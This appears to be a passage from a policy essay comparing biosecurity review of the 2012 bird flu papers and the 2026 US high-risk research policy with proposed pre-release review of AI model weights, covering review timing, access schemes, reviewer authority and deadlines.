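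Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance. The 2025 suspension stays in force until they have issued it and the review system is running. According to 虎嗅网, agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, and these would remain suspended under the new policy. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

### Review at the end comes too late

By the time the biosecurity board read the bird flu papers, the altered viruses existed, Fouchier had described his virus at a conference, and both journals had the full text. The dispute also drew attention to the research. Lewis and colleagues warn that a late attempt at secrecy can show attackers which methods experts fear most. The board concluded that reviewers should deal with such risks early in a project instead of waiting for a finished manuscript.

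Before training a model, an AI developer can also agree with reviewers on which abilities would prevent publication, decide what hazardous text to leave out of the training data, and arrange security for the weights. It should do this before it promises anyone an open release, while its plans are still easy to change.

Early review would be less complete for AI than for biology, though. A scientist who proposes to make a virus spread more easily knows what the experiment might produce, but a developer can't predict exactly what a large model will be able to do. Reviewers therefore still need to test the finished weights.

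Under the 2026 policy, biology researchers who unexpectedly find that their work may have crossed into the banned category must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. An AI developer could similarly test partly trained versions of its model at agreed points and call in reviewers if one did unexpectedly well in biology or hacking. The developer would not need to stop training, since it could still decide to host the model instead of releasing its weights, but reviewers would have weeks or months longer to prepare.

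Any review system also needs a way to decide which projects to review. The 2012 list of 15 pathogens and toxins was easy to apply but could miss dangerous work on anything else. The 2026 definition covers much more, but scientists can't always tell whether it applies to their work. The European Union's computing threshold for AI models, like the 2012 list, is easy to apply but could miss dangerous models that fall outside it. A sensible rule for weights would combine a numerical threshold with a power to call in other models, as European law does, and add random checks of models that their developers consider harmless.

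### Withheld information needs a way to reach people

Redaction failed in 2012 largely because the board recommended it before anyone had a way to distribute the redacted details. Health officials could not wait for governments to create one. If reviewers block a model's publication without arranging another form of access, hospitals and software maintainers will have similarly good reasons to press for publication.

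A developer can limit access to a model by hosting it, but somebody still has to decide who qualifies. In the bird flu case, some of the countries that most needed the findings had supplied the virus samples, so excluding them would have been unfair and bad for public health. An access scheme for a dangerous AI model could have the same problem if it admitted only the developer's largest customers. The developer and reviewers should agree on the criteria and on an organisation to handle disputes before they know whether they will need them.

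Removing a dangerous skill from a model before publishing it is like redacting a paper. The Geneva group thought knowledgeable scientists could fill the gaps in the bird flu papers, and people who fine-tune a model may likewise restore what its developer removed. Reviewers should therefore ask how hard it would be to recover the skill and how many people could do it.

### Reviewers need authority and a deadline

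The biosecurity board had expertise but no power to stop publication. Its advice delayed the papers because the editors and authors chose to cooperate. That worked with two respected journals and scientists who depended on public funding, but it might not work with an AI company racing a competitor. The Dutch government could stop publication, but only under a law that many scientists thought did not apply to research papers. A reviewer of model weights would need clear legal authority over publication itself, or at least a contract with the developer that gave the reviewer the final decision.

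Halting research for review without a binding deadline can do a lot of damage, because researchers can lose staff and funding while they wait, even if reviewers eventually decide that their work is safe. The 60-day research pause lasted about a year. Agencies suspended tuberculosis projects in 2025 without setting an end date, and the new review body's 90-day target is not binding.

For model weights, even 90 days may be too long, because a competitor could publish an equivalent model first. Reviewers should usually aim for about 30 days and explain publicly if they need more. Otherwise they could block a model by failing to reach a decision, and the developer would have nothing to appeal.

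### Where weights differ from papers

A paper on a dangerous virus is useful only to people who can do the lab work. Lewis and colleagues list money, time, equipment and tacit knowledge (practical skill learned by doing) among the limits on who can misuse biological information. As far as anyone knows, nobody has made a weapon from the bird flu papers in the 14 years since they came out. That is some evidence that publishing them was the right choice, but it is weak evidence about releasing model weights, because far more people can run a model than can work safely with a lethal virus.

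The difference between a model and a paper is greatest in hacking, where a model can carry out much of an attack itself. In biology, somebody who has downloaded a model still needs a laboratory. But the model can answer their questions and suggest why an experiment went wrong, while a paper gives every reader the same text. Lewis and colleagues argue that information is especially hazardous if it makes up for something an attacker lacks. A model that could replace years of laboratory experience would be more dangerous in this respect than most papers.

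Reviewers can also judge a paper more easily than a model, because nobody can learn what a model can do by reading its weights. The people in Geneva read both bird flu papers during a two-day meeting and knew exactly what each would reveal. Experts still disagreed sharply about Fouchier's paper, so reviewers of weights should expect even more disagreement.

An AI developer has a much better alternative to publication than a scientist does. Scientists need a paper's methods to check and build on its results, and once they have read those methods, nobody can take the knowledge back. A developer can host a model without publishing its weights and switch it off later. Users who have only this hosted access lose much less than the bird flu researchers would have lost if their methods had stayed secret. So a developer can reasonably withhold a model's weights on weaker evidence of danger than a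 journal should need to refuse a paper.

The US government pays for much of the biological research it wants to control, so it can set conditions before the work starts. It has less influence over AI companies that raise their own money. Even in biology, the 2026 policy leaves privately funded research largely to future rules or laws. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that a Senate committee sent to the full chamber in September 2025, would establish a Life Sciences Research Security Board.

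The 2026 policy also generally exempts purely computational research, including the development of models that design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern. An American laboratory that used such a model to plan a dangerous experiment could therefore lose its federal funding, but the policy would not stop the model's developer from publishing the weights. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments that combine AI and biology.
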